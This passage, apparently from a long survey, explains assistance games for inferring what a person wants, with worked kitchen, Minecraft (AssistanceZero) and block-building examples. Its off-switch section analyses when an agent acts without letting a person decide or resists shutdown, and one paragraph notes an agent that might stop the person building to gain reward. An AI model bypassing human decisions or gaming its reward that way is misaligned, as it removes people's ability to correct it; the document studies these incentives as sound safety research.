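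|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs | 100% | 33% |
| Picking the likeliest candidate directly | 59–63% | 32–34% |
| Stating a probability for every candidate | 56–61% | 27–33% |
| Answering without any candidates | not applicable | 33–37% |

Comparing answers in pairs always identified the right one when it was among the options, but had no advantage when the model had to come up with the answer itself. The test was small and used questions with known answers, unlike questions about what a person wants. Even so, it suggests that when the possible goals cannot be listed in advance, an agent needs to get better at proposing goals more than at ranking them.

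GOOD's placeholder is meant to catch the cases where every proposal is wrong. The kitchen example shows how much an "other" category can do. Suppose the agent's prior is 45% tea, 45% soup and 10% something else, and that a person who wants something else is equally likely to step left or right. With $\beta = 1$ in the Boltzmann formula:

| What the person does | Tea | Soup | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
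| Nothing yet | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Two steps left | 92% | 2% | 7% |
| Left, right, left, right | 31% | 31% | 39% |

The "other" category works when the behaviour fits none of the listed goals, as with someone pacing. But the person walking to the painkillers beside the kettle looks just like someone going to make tea, so the agent becomes less likely to suspect an unlisted goal. To recognise the real goal, the agent would have to think of painkillers itself or hear about them.

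Conversation makes this easier, because the person can mention what the agent has missed and GOOD proposes new lists as the conversation goes on. That works only if the person already knows what they want. The simulated people did, because their profiles were complete from the start and they were simply instructed not to reveal everything at once. The formal model allows goals to change, but these experiments mostly test how well an agent uncovers existing goals.

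### Goals that take shape along the way

Real shoppers may not have a complete profile to reveal. Ma and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them. For example, someone designing a new kitchen may ask for plenty of storage, then see a sketch with an island and realise that they want to face their guests while cooking.

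In *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2023) argue that software should cooperate with designers rather than try to automate their work. Their agent uses a model of how a designer thinks to infer the designer's goals, and tries to help without getting in the way. If the designer keeps the final say, they can reject a sketch based on a wrong guess before anything is built.

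An agent can still learn from a designer's choices, but it has to consider what the designer knew when making them. Suppose the person planning the kitchen chooses a layout along one wall five times, without ever having thought of an island. The agent then shows them an island, and they choose it over the wall layout twice. Assume that the better layout is worth one unit more, that $\beta = 1$, and that the agent starts at 50–50:

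- An agent that counts all seven choices as choices between the two layouts becomes 95% sure that the wall layout is better for this person.
- An agent that counts only the two choices made after the person saw the island puts the wall layout at 12%.

The second agent is closer to the truth if the person has learned something. It could be wrong if the island appealed only because it was new, and two choices are little evidence. It also has to know what the person has considered, but it can keep track only of its own sketches, not of kitchens the person has seen at friends' houses.

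Committing early does particular harm here because it stops the person from finding out what they want. Let the wall layout be worth 5 to the person. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that an island would be worth 9 and a 70% chance that it would be worth 2. The person can't say which until they see a sketch, which costs 0.5 in time and effort:

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
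| Builds the wall layout | 5 |
| Builds the island | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1 |
| Sketches the island, then lets the person choose | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 − 0.5 = 5.7 |

The island is probably the worse choice, but it is still worth sketching. Asking "Would you like an island?" would not replace the sketch, because the person doesn't know yet. The person would probably thank an agent that simply built the wall layout, and the agent would take the thanks as proof that it had understood the goal. The agent that kept setting up the first tolerable desk made the same mistake.

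When the designer rejects a suggestion, it may not suit them, or they may not have seen its advantages, and the agent has to work out which. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023), the agent does this by inferring the person's biases along with their reward function. In the experiments, advice that adapted to those biases earned the person more reward than automation did. Combining advice with automation earned more still, but lost some of the safety that comes from leaving decisions to the person. The experiments assume that the person already has a reward function but can't state it, so they don't show what happens when the person's goal is still forming.

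The agent's choice of sketches also affects which goal the person ends up with. This creates a separate problem when the agent has a reason to prefer one goal over another.

### Is a reward function the right thing to infer?

Every method so far assumes that some reward function describes what the person wants, even if it is hidden or takes time to emerge. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a function is often the wrong thing to look for. Two of its objections matter most here.

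Preferences leave out the reasons behind them. An agent may learn that a person prefers a kitchen island to a wall layout, but not that they want to be a good host. If the person moves to a flat with no room for an island, the preference is useless. An agent that knew the reason could still put the table where the cook can see it.

The other is that people's values may have no common scale. Suppose the person cares about storage and about company:

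| Layout | Score for storage | Score for company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along one wall | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Along one wall, with an extra drawer | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Island | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Narrow corridor | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The person is torn between the wall layout and the island, and adding the drawer improves the wall layout but leaves them torn. A single reward function can't represent this. If being torn meant that the two options were worth the same, the wall layout would equal the island with or without the drawer. The drawer would then be worth nothing, but the person prefers to have it. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

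A defender of reward functions might say that the person has a slight preference but hasn't noticed it. This is hard to rule out for one drawer, because noisy choices between nearly equal options look much like choices by someone who is torn. It becomes less plausible if the agent keeps adding improvements and the person still can't decide.

A better reply is to replace the single number with a separate reward function for each thing the person cares about, and keep the rest of the method. The agent then rejects a layout only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. In the table, this rules out the corridor and the wall layout without the drawer, and the agent leaves the choice between the other two to the person. An agent that averaged the scores would build the wall layout with the drawer, using a trade-off the person had never made. The same approach can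 handle changing goals if the reward depends on everything that has happened so far, including what the person has seen.

Letting the reward depend on the whole history answers the claim that reward functions cannot represent such people, but it makes learning harder. Such a reward can fit almost any behaviour, so small errors in the human model become dangerous again. This approach therefore works best when the agent tracks a few things that the person has said they care about.

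Open-Universe Assistance Games again reduces a person's goals to a single number, because its reward counts how many are satisfied. For the marketing manager, a lemon cake with frosting and almonds scores the same as a nut-free lemon cake without frosting. Each meets two of her three goals, although the almonds could put her in hospital. GOOD avoids this problem in practice only because it doesn't maximise the count. Instead, a language model chooses the action, with instructions to reject goal lists that are dangerous to the person.

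Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose that agents follow standards that suit their role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people they affect agree on. A rule such as "never ignore an allergy" fits this proposal well, because the agent can follow it without weighing the allergy against frosting. But the agent can't tell from such standards whether this particular person would like an island. It still has to learn that from the person, and it may have to show them an island to do so.

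## How should an agent act while it is still unsure?

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, argues that an agent should plan its learning and its help together, because it misses chances to help if it waits until it has learned the goal.

The simplest alternative has two separate stages. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective by one of the researchers behind the assistive bandit experiments, describes a naive plan of this kind from that time, which was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an agent to maximise the resulting reward function.

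### Making the crust before choosing the filling

On the podcast TalkRL, Shah illustrated the argument with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. The robot can't reach her and doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so it can make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie.

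Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another hour, and Alice comes home at six. A robot that makes the crust before she arrives and then asks which filling she wants can serve the pie at seven. A two-stage robot can't plan to ask halfway through, because it has to finish learning before it starts making the pie. It can guess the filling and start right away, with a one-in-three chance of being right if the three fillings are equally likely, or it can wait until six to ask and serve the pie at eight.

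An agent that plans its learning and its actions together can also tell which questions are worth asking. If a robot's only goal is to learn Alice's reward function, it has reason to ask what colour she would paint her house or where she would hide if Martians landed, because the answers are part of that function. A robot that also plans its own actions can recognise that these answers won't help it cook dinner, and put off the questions until they become relevant.

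The agent can also learn from someone while helping them. In another of Shah's examples, a robot loads the dishwasher, which is safe whatever the person is doing. When it sees them collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl.

A two-stage agent could repeat its stages, updating its belief after every step and then choosing the action that looks best. This lets it fetch the mixing bowl too. But it still plans each action as if it will never learn anything more, so it undervalues waiting and asking. The two approaches are equivalent only when all the communication comes before all the action.

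Shah adds that the comparison is about what an agent does once it is helping someone, and that designers could train either kind with human feedback. The comparison is between ideal agents and does not settle how to build them.

An agent that expects to learn the goal later should keep its options open until then. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies the extreme case, in which the agent learns nothing until time $t$ and then learns the whole reward function. In slightly simplified notation, it should choose its early actions to maximise

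$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\, r(s_i;\theta) + \gamma^t\, V^*(s_t;\theta)\right]$$

where $V^*(s_t;\theta)$ is the most that the agent could still earn from state $s_t$ if the goal were $\theta$. The second term rewards the agent for reaching a state from which it can serve many possible goals. Suppose a robot tidies the kitchen before the person comes down, and pouring the leftover stock away saves it 0.1 units of effort compared with putting it in the fridge. If there is a 50% chance that the person will want soup, which is worth 1 to them, pouring the stock away costs 0.5 on average. The robot should use the fridge.

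### From two players to one

Finding the best plan for two players is hard because each player's best action depends on how the other behaves. Assuming a fixed model of the human removes this difficulty. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed that the assistance game then becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state.

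The hidden part of the state is the goal. The full state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and the person becomes part of the environment:

$$P(s', a^H \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; P(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

This only works while $\pi_H$ stays fixed, because the agent uses it to interpret what the person does.

### Act, ask or wait

In the kitchen with the kettle at the far left and the stove at the far right, one step left raised the belief in tea to 0.88. Let the right help now be worth 1 and the wrong help −2, because the agent has to clear up after itself. Asking costs 0.2, since it interrupts the person, and they always answer truthfully. Waiting for one more step costs 0.1, because the help comes later. Then:

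- Acting now is worth 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 2 = 0.64.
- Asking leads to the right help for certain, so it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.80.
- Waiting has two possible results. With a probability of 0.79, the person steps left again, the belief rises to 0.98, and acting is then worth 0.95. With a probability of 0.21, they step right, the belief falls back to 0.5, and the agent does best to ask, which is worth 0.80. Waiting is therefore worth 0.79 × 0.95 + 0.21 × 0.80 − 0.1 = 0.82.

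Waiting wins narrowly. If it cost 0.15, it would be worth only 0.77, and the agent should ask.

To find the best choice at any belief, let $b$ be the belief in tea and $m$ the probability of the more likely goal. The value of the best plan is

$$V(b) = \max\left\{\,3m - 2,\;\; 0.8,\;\; -0.1 + \sum_{a} P(a \mid b)\, V(b_a)\right\}$$

The three entries are the values of acting, asking and waiting, and $b_a$ is the agent's belief after the person takes step $a$. The value of waiting includes the value of the best choice afterwards, which may be to ask.

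| Belief in tea | Act now | Ask | Wait one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | **0.80** | 0.72 |
| 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 | **0.82** |
| 0.98 | **0.95** | 0.80 | 0.87 |

When the agent's belief is 50–50, it should ask, because a single step is unlikely to resolve its uncertainty. At 0.88, it should wait, because one more step probably will. An agent that updates its belief but never plans to learn more would act at 0.88, since the expected payoff of 0.64 is better than doing nothing, but it would get 0.18 less than if it had waited.

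Asking is better than acting when the agent's chance of being wrong is greater than

$$\frac{c}{1 + L}$$

where $c$ is the cost of asking and $L$ is the harm done by the wrong help. Here that is 0.2/3, or about 7%. If the wrong help cost 19 instead of 2, a 1% chance of being wrong would be enough to justify a question. An agent that always asks below some fixed level of confidence will therefore pester people about mugs or take too many chances with anything important.

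All these figures are for $\beta = 1$. After two steps left, the agent is 98% sure of tea and expects 0.95 from acting. If the person's true $\beta$ is 0.1, the same two steps justify only 60% confidence in tea, and acting is worth 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. Asking is worth 0.80, so the agent's overconfidence lowers its expected payoff by 1.00.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. An agent that assumes $\beta = 0.1$ when the truth is 1 asks an unnecessary question and gets 0.80 instead of 0.95. When an agent can ask and mistakes are serious, it is safer to underestimate how reliable people are, but this protection is lost if nobody is there to answer.

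### Letting the person stop it

The agent can also start helping and leave the person free to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with an agent that has three choices: act without asking the person, switch itself off, or let the person decide. It shows that the agent has an incentive to let the person decide if the person is somewhat rational and the agent is unsure what they want.

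*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the agent's uncertainty with a probability $p$ that its action is good for the person. With the kitchen's rewards, acting regardless is worth $3p - 2$ and switching off is worth 0. If the person always allows the right help and stops the wrong help, letting them decide is worth $p$, which is never less than either. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, it is worth $(1-\varepsilon)p - 2\varepsilon(1-p)$:

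| Agent's probability that its help is right | Act regardless | Let a perfect judge decide | Let someone decide who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

At 0.88, the agent gains from listening to either the perfect judge or the imperfect one. At 0.98, it gains very little from the perfect judge and loses by listening to the imperfect one. The person must be right more than 96% of the time for listening to help at 0.98, compared with 79% at 0.88.

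The agent's incentive to let the person decide is therefore weakest when the agent is most confident, even if that confidence is unjustified. The agent that used the wrong $\beta$ is 98% sure of tea, so it expects to gain less than 0.04 by letting a perfect judge decide. If that took time worth 0.05 to the person, the agent would act without them. With the correct belief of 0.60, letting the person decide is worth 0.80 more than acting.

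*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a version of the game in which the person can issue a shutdown command and the agent can block a shutdown or cause one. One requirement is that the command should work as an emergency stop, with a value that doesn't depend on the task. A command that met this requirement would still work when the agent was sure about the tea but wrong. A more modest solution is to have the agent advise and leave the decision to the person, as De Peuter and Kaski do.

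### Helping to build one of 10^400 houses

With only two possible goals in the kitchen, a person can work out the best plan by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn to plan this way when it couldn't list the goals. Their Minecraft game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20.

Each goal is a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. The person can see a blueprint and the agent can't. Both can move around and place or break blocks. An action that brings the building one block closer to the blueprint earns +1, and one that takes it a block further away earns −1. The agent can help with some tasks while knowing almost nothing about the goal, such as digging out the foundation after the person has marked its outline, but it needs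 to know a great deal to help with decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The agent easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't.

This happened because the rewards were too noisy to learn from. The agent and the person share their reward, so the agent's score varied with what the person was doing. Even a sensible guess about a block sometimes earned −1. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the agent stopped doing both. It never learned that watching the person would have improved its guesses.

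Rewarding the agent only for its own blocks reduced the noise and helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the agent might earn more reward by preventing the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict and to act separately, then combines the two when it plans. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game, so it can calculate what each move leads to. A helper doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will score, so AssistanceZero's neural network has four outputs:

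1. The *policy* output estimates which actions are worth considering.
2. The *value* output estimates how much reward is still to come.
3. The *goal* output gives the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house.
4. The *human action* output gives the probability of each thing the person might do next.

To choose an action, the agent simulates many possible futures. In each one, it does the following:

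1. It picks an action that has done well in earlier simulations, or one that the policy output favours and it has rarely tried.
2. It draws the person's next action from the fourth output.
3. It adds both actions to the imagined history $h'$ and estimates the reward by averaging over the goals that the network now predicts:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_{\theta} r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

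4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation that it hasn't simulated before. It uses the value output to estimate the rest, then updates the scores of the actions that led there.

The agent doesn't need to consider each of the $10^{400}$ houses, because the reward for a block depends only on what belongs in that position. If the goal output gives stone an 80% chance in an empty position, the expected reward for placing stone there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

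AssistanceZero still accounts for what it can learn while helping when it plans. It adds the actions it imagines the person taking to the history, so its prediction of the house changes as the simulation goes on. The kitchen robot worked out the value of waiting in the same way, by imagining the next footstep and what it would then believe.

During training, the program knows the simulated person's blueprint and can correct the goal predictions directly. The agent therefore gets a clear lesson about the goal even when its rewards are noisy. The first tests used a simulated person who had learned by imitating people, and 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training:

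| Helper | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and selected actions directly from the policy output, so the extra computation during play doesn't explain its lead. Without the part of the network that retains information from earlier steps, the helper built nothing useful, which makes sense because the evidence about the goal is in what the person has already done.

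### Choosing a simulated person

The agent can only learn to help the kind of person it trains with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. Two learned to build by maximising reward, and one of these was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of 18 games played by five people, who built alone in half the games and had help from an experienced player in the other half. The last three combined imitation with search, using a method called piKL that looks for high-reward actions a person would plausibly take.

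| Human model | Error in predicting people who build alone | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, people alone | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, people with a helper | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, people alone | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
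| piKL, people with a helper | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | not applicable | 80% | 95% |

The error is a cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people did. The models that maximise reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitators predicted people well but were too slow, probably because their small mistakes added up. The piKL models came close to people on both measures.

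Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a helper with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. Helpers trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with the piKL models did best overall. The Boltzmann formula is convenient for calculating what a footstep suggests about a person's goal, but here an approximation of it was a poor model of a person, far worse than a few hours of recordings combined with planning.

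The imitators also predicted people's actions better when they had memory of earlier steps, although the formal model assumes that a person's next action depends only on the current state and the goal. Memory may help an imitator estimate how skilled a particular player is.

### From simulated builders to real ones

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model based on both kinds of recording. They compared AssistanceZero with two helpers whose training was modelled on how companies train language models. The first, which resembled autocomplete, learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprints, and it acted only when it was confident. The second was the first helper, trained further to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings.

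| Helper | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 27% of their work, while the others saved about 2%. It had an advantage because it had trained with the same simulated person used in the test.

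The study with real people removes that advantage. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it in four conditions in random order: alone, with the imitating helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human who couldn't see the blueprint either. They didn't know which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone.

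Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too tall and the person broke one extra block, it worked out the right height and removed the rest. Nobody had programmed it to do this. The person's action changed the assistant's prediction of the house, and its search then found the blocks that no longer fitted.

Sixteen people are enough to show a difference as large as that between 3.1 and 1.7, though the estimate of the gap to the human expert is less precise. The comparison also favours AssistanceZero because it practised in a simulator that had access to the correct house, whereas the imitating helper had only nine recorded games by an expert. The study shows that practising with a good simulated person can work much better than copying a few examples of good help.

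Laidlaw and colleagues' work doesn't show that assistance games are better than RLHF, because they did not run a full RLHF baseline, only an equivalent of the imitation stage that comes before it. They argue that RLHF normally has raters compare single replies, and that single moves in Minecraft are too hard to judge. More than half of a helper's actions are steps, and nobody can say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They also point out that language models trained only by imitation can often come close to those trained with RLHF. This defence is reasonable, but the comparison that matters most for language-model assistants is still missing.

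One proposal is to train such an assistant with an assistance game. One language model would play a person with a task, such as fixing a program, and another would try to help through conversation. A third, given the task, would judge the final result.

### What repeated help can guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in one game, but nothing guarantees that it finds the best way to help. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove such guarantees for a simpler game that a person and an agent play over and over, such as once every evening. Each of the $T$ rounds has three steps:

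1. The person sees their goal for this round, $\theta^{(t)}$, and takes one action.
2. The agent sees the action but not the goal, and responds with one action of its own.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and both see how large it was.

The third step makes the agent's task easier than in the ordinary assistance game, where it never sees the reward. But the person and the agent start without a common language. The person might touch the kettle to mean tea and the ladle to mean soup, but the agent has to learn what these actions mean, and the person has to learn how the agent responds.

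Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares what the pair earned with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H^*,\, \pi_A^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^*, \pi_A^*; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the agent's policy. Their main result is a pair of efficient learning methods, one for each player, whose regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ when $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. Since $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair of policies would earn 1 every evening, the learners will eventually average at least about 0.63.

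The average shortfall may take a long time to shrink. If regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many evenings. If the person and the agent start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the agent, regret grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many evenings.

With ten goals and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ possible pairs of policies. The methods avoid searching through them all by exploiting diminishing returns. Each new signal that the agent understands helps the person less if they already have other good ways to get what they want. For problems with this structure, efficient methods that build up a solution gradually can guarantee 63% of the best result. No efficient method can guarantee more unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms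 exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. This limit applies to the hardest cases, so the methods may do much better in a real kitchen.

The goals can change from one evening to the next, but the guarantee requires the whole sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a person who comes to want soup because the robot keeps making it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when goals can depend on earlier rounds.

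The person also has to follow a learning method. In each round, the person uses all the earlier goals to compute a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the agent, that would have worked well for those goals, and then follows their own policy. The person's method should change plans rarely, while the agent's method should adapt quickly when the plan changes. The guarantee therefore covers only a person who chooses their actions partly for the agent's benefit and keeps to a plan long enough for the agent to learn it.

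## What changes when the person knows the agent is learning from them?

Someone who wants tea and has noticed the robot watching may take a more obvious route to the kettle than usual, or hold up a mug on the way. They are still making tea, but they are also showing the robot what they want. Most of the inference methods described so far assume that each action is only meant to make progress towards the tea, so a robot using them can misread a person who is trying to help it learn.

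### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. The person should also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate, neither of which an expert working alone would do.

A small game about office supplies proves the point. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The agent watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The agent starts by treating every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

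A person who acted as if alone would make two of whichever item they valued more, and one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. Suppose the agent expects this, and $\theta$ is 0.49:

| The person makes | Value | The agent then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making one of each leaves the person 0.02 worse off on their own turn but the pair 4.08 better off. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). So when an agent expects people to act as if they were alone, they have a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers to expect experienced users to do this.

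In simulations with 500 random sets of reward parameters, an agent learned from one path through a grid. A simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the agent learned little about anywhere else. A simulated teacher chose paths that showed more of what was valuable, and the agent learned a better reward function by all three measures. Teaching worked best when the agent expected a moderately reliable person. If the agent expects a perfect person, many reward functions predict the same path, so the teacher can't show which is right.

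### When no move can correct the agent

An agent that ignores teaching can also leave the person with no way to get what they want. Lazarski and Fisac give an example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A person and a robot are building one of two four-block structures and have already stacked two blocks. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The wide structure needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top.

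Someone working alone has only one good next move if they want the wide structure, but two equally good ones if they want the tall one. Let $b$ be the agent's prior probability that the person wants the wide structure. If the person places a block at the side, an agent that expects them to act as if alone believes

$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1 - b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

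With a prior of 0.2, the probability of the other structure has a limit of 0.33, however reliable the agent assumes the person to be. In the earlier example of boiling water, a prior of 0.5 gave a limit of 2/3. The agent still thinks the tall structure is twice as likely, so it completes it by putting the last block on top.

If the person instead puts their block on top, the agent becomes certain that they want the tall structure and adds the last block at the side. The agent therefore completes the tall structure whatever the person does. This holds for any prior below 1/3.

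### How reasoning about a teacher removes the limit

Lazarski and Fisac remove the limit by having the agent imagine a person who thinks about how the agent will respond:

1. The agent starts with an imagined person who acts as if alone.
2. It works out how a simpler agent, which expects that person, would respond to each move. This simpler agent sometimes makes mistakes.
3. It works out which move a person would choose if they anticipated those responses.
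4. It interprets the real person's move as the choice of the person in step 3.

Each correct block earns +1 and each wrong one −1. With a prior of 0.2 and $\beta = 1$ for the simpler agent, the person in step 3 expects these totals from the last two blocks:

| What the person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide structure | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall structure | 1.32 | 1.76 |

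Someone who wants the tall structure now has a reason to put their block on top, because doing so removes all doubt about the goal and makes the simpler agent less likely to make a mistake. A perfectly reliable person would therefore put a block at the side only if they wanted the wide structure, so the agent can be certain after one move, whatever its prior.

This argument depends on the simpler agent making mistakes. If it never made any, someone who wanted the tall structure would get it with either move and would have no reason to prefer one. The argument also requires the real person to be very reliable. With these figures, a block at the side raises the agent's belief in the wide structure to 0.95 if the person's $\beta$ is 10, but to 0.53 if it is 3 and only 0.31 if it is 1. At $\beta = 1$, the agent would still complete the wrong structure.

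Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in what they call *action-separable* games. In these games, the imagined teacher's best moves for one goal are never best for another, and making them works out as well as playing alongside an agent that already knows the goal. The office-supplies game meets neither condition, because it has only three moves for a whole range of preferences, and making one of each usually leaves the person slightly worse off.

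For a game that qualifies, the calculation is fast, with a running time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of moves open to each player. Lazarski and Fisac tested it on the block example by calculating the agent's belief for a range of priors and values of $\beta$. The results confirm that the limit disappears, but no people took part, so they don't show whether people would choose the moves the agent expects.

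### Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher

People may not be teaching at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two mistakes an agent can make about this. Let $H_0$ be a person who acts as if alone and $H_1$ a person who teaches. $R_0$ and $R_1$ are agents that respond as well as possible to $H_0$ and $H_1$ respectively. If $U$ is the reward that a pair earns, then

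$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

The proof has three steps. First, $R_0$ is the best response to someone who acts as if alone, so $R_1$ does no better with that person. Second, a teacher adapts to $R_0$, so they do at least as well with it as someone who doesn't adapt. Third, $R_1$ is the best response to a teacher. Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is therefore never better than the opposite mistake, and is often worse.

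In the block example, with a prior of 0.2 and perfectly reliable people, each pair completes the right structure this often:

| | The person teaches | The person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent expects a teacher | 100% | 60% |
| The agent expects someone acting as if alone | 80% | 80% |

The 60% comes from ordinary people who want the tall structure. Half of them put their block at the side, and the agent takes this as clear evidence that they want the wide one. In this example, expecting a teacher helps the agent only if more than half of people teach.

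Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and also earned the points that the learner scored. The participants who were teaching often visited several safe colours and walked in loops over safe tiles to show the learner which colours were safe.

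An agent that expected a teacher did slightly worse than one that didn't, even with the people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. It did better than the other agent when simulated teachers behaved exactly as the teaching model predicted. But only 70% of the real teachers fit that model better, and the other 30% looked more like people acting as if alone. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the agent that expected a teacher fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the other agent's hardly changed. This drop is too small to explain the result with real people, so their teaching must have differed from the model in other ways too.

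A human model that predicted the teachers' actions much better didn't help the agent infer the reward function. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example, adapted here to a kitchen. Suppose soup makers and tea makers are equally likely to boil water first, but soup is twice as popular, so two of every three people who boil water first want soup. An agent that knows how both groups behave but wrongly thinks tea and soup are equally popular gives soup a probability of 50% when it sees someone boil water first. If the agent also overestimates how often soup makers boil water first, that second error could offset the wrong prior and bring its estimate to the correct 67%.

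Lazarski and Fisac reply that an agent that expects a teacher responds more to what the person does, even if its model of them is wrong, and so gives the person more control over the outcome. This holds in the blocks example, where the person can get whichever structure they want from an agent that expects a teacher, but has no move that gets the wide structure from one that doesn't.

The reply doesn't show that expecting a teacher makes inference more accurate, and control is useful only if people know which move to make. Someone who wanted the tall structure and got the wide one might learn to put the block on top next time. The people in Milli and Dragan's data couldn't learn this way because they never saw what an agent did with their demonstration. The case for expecting a teacher is therefore stronger when people work with the same agent repeatedly and can easily undo its mistakes.

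### People who are still learning what they like

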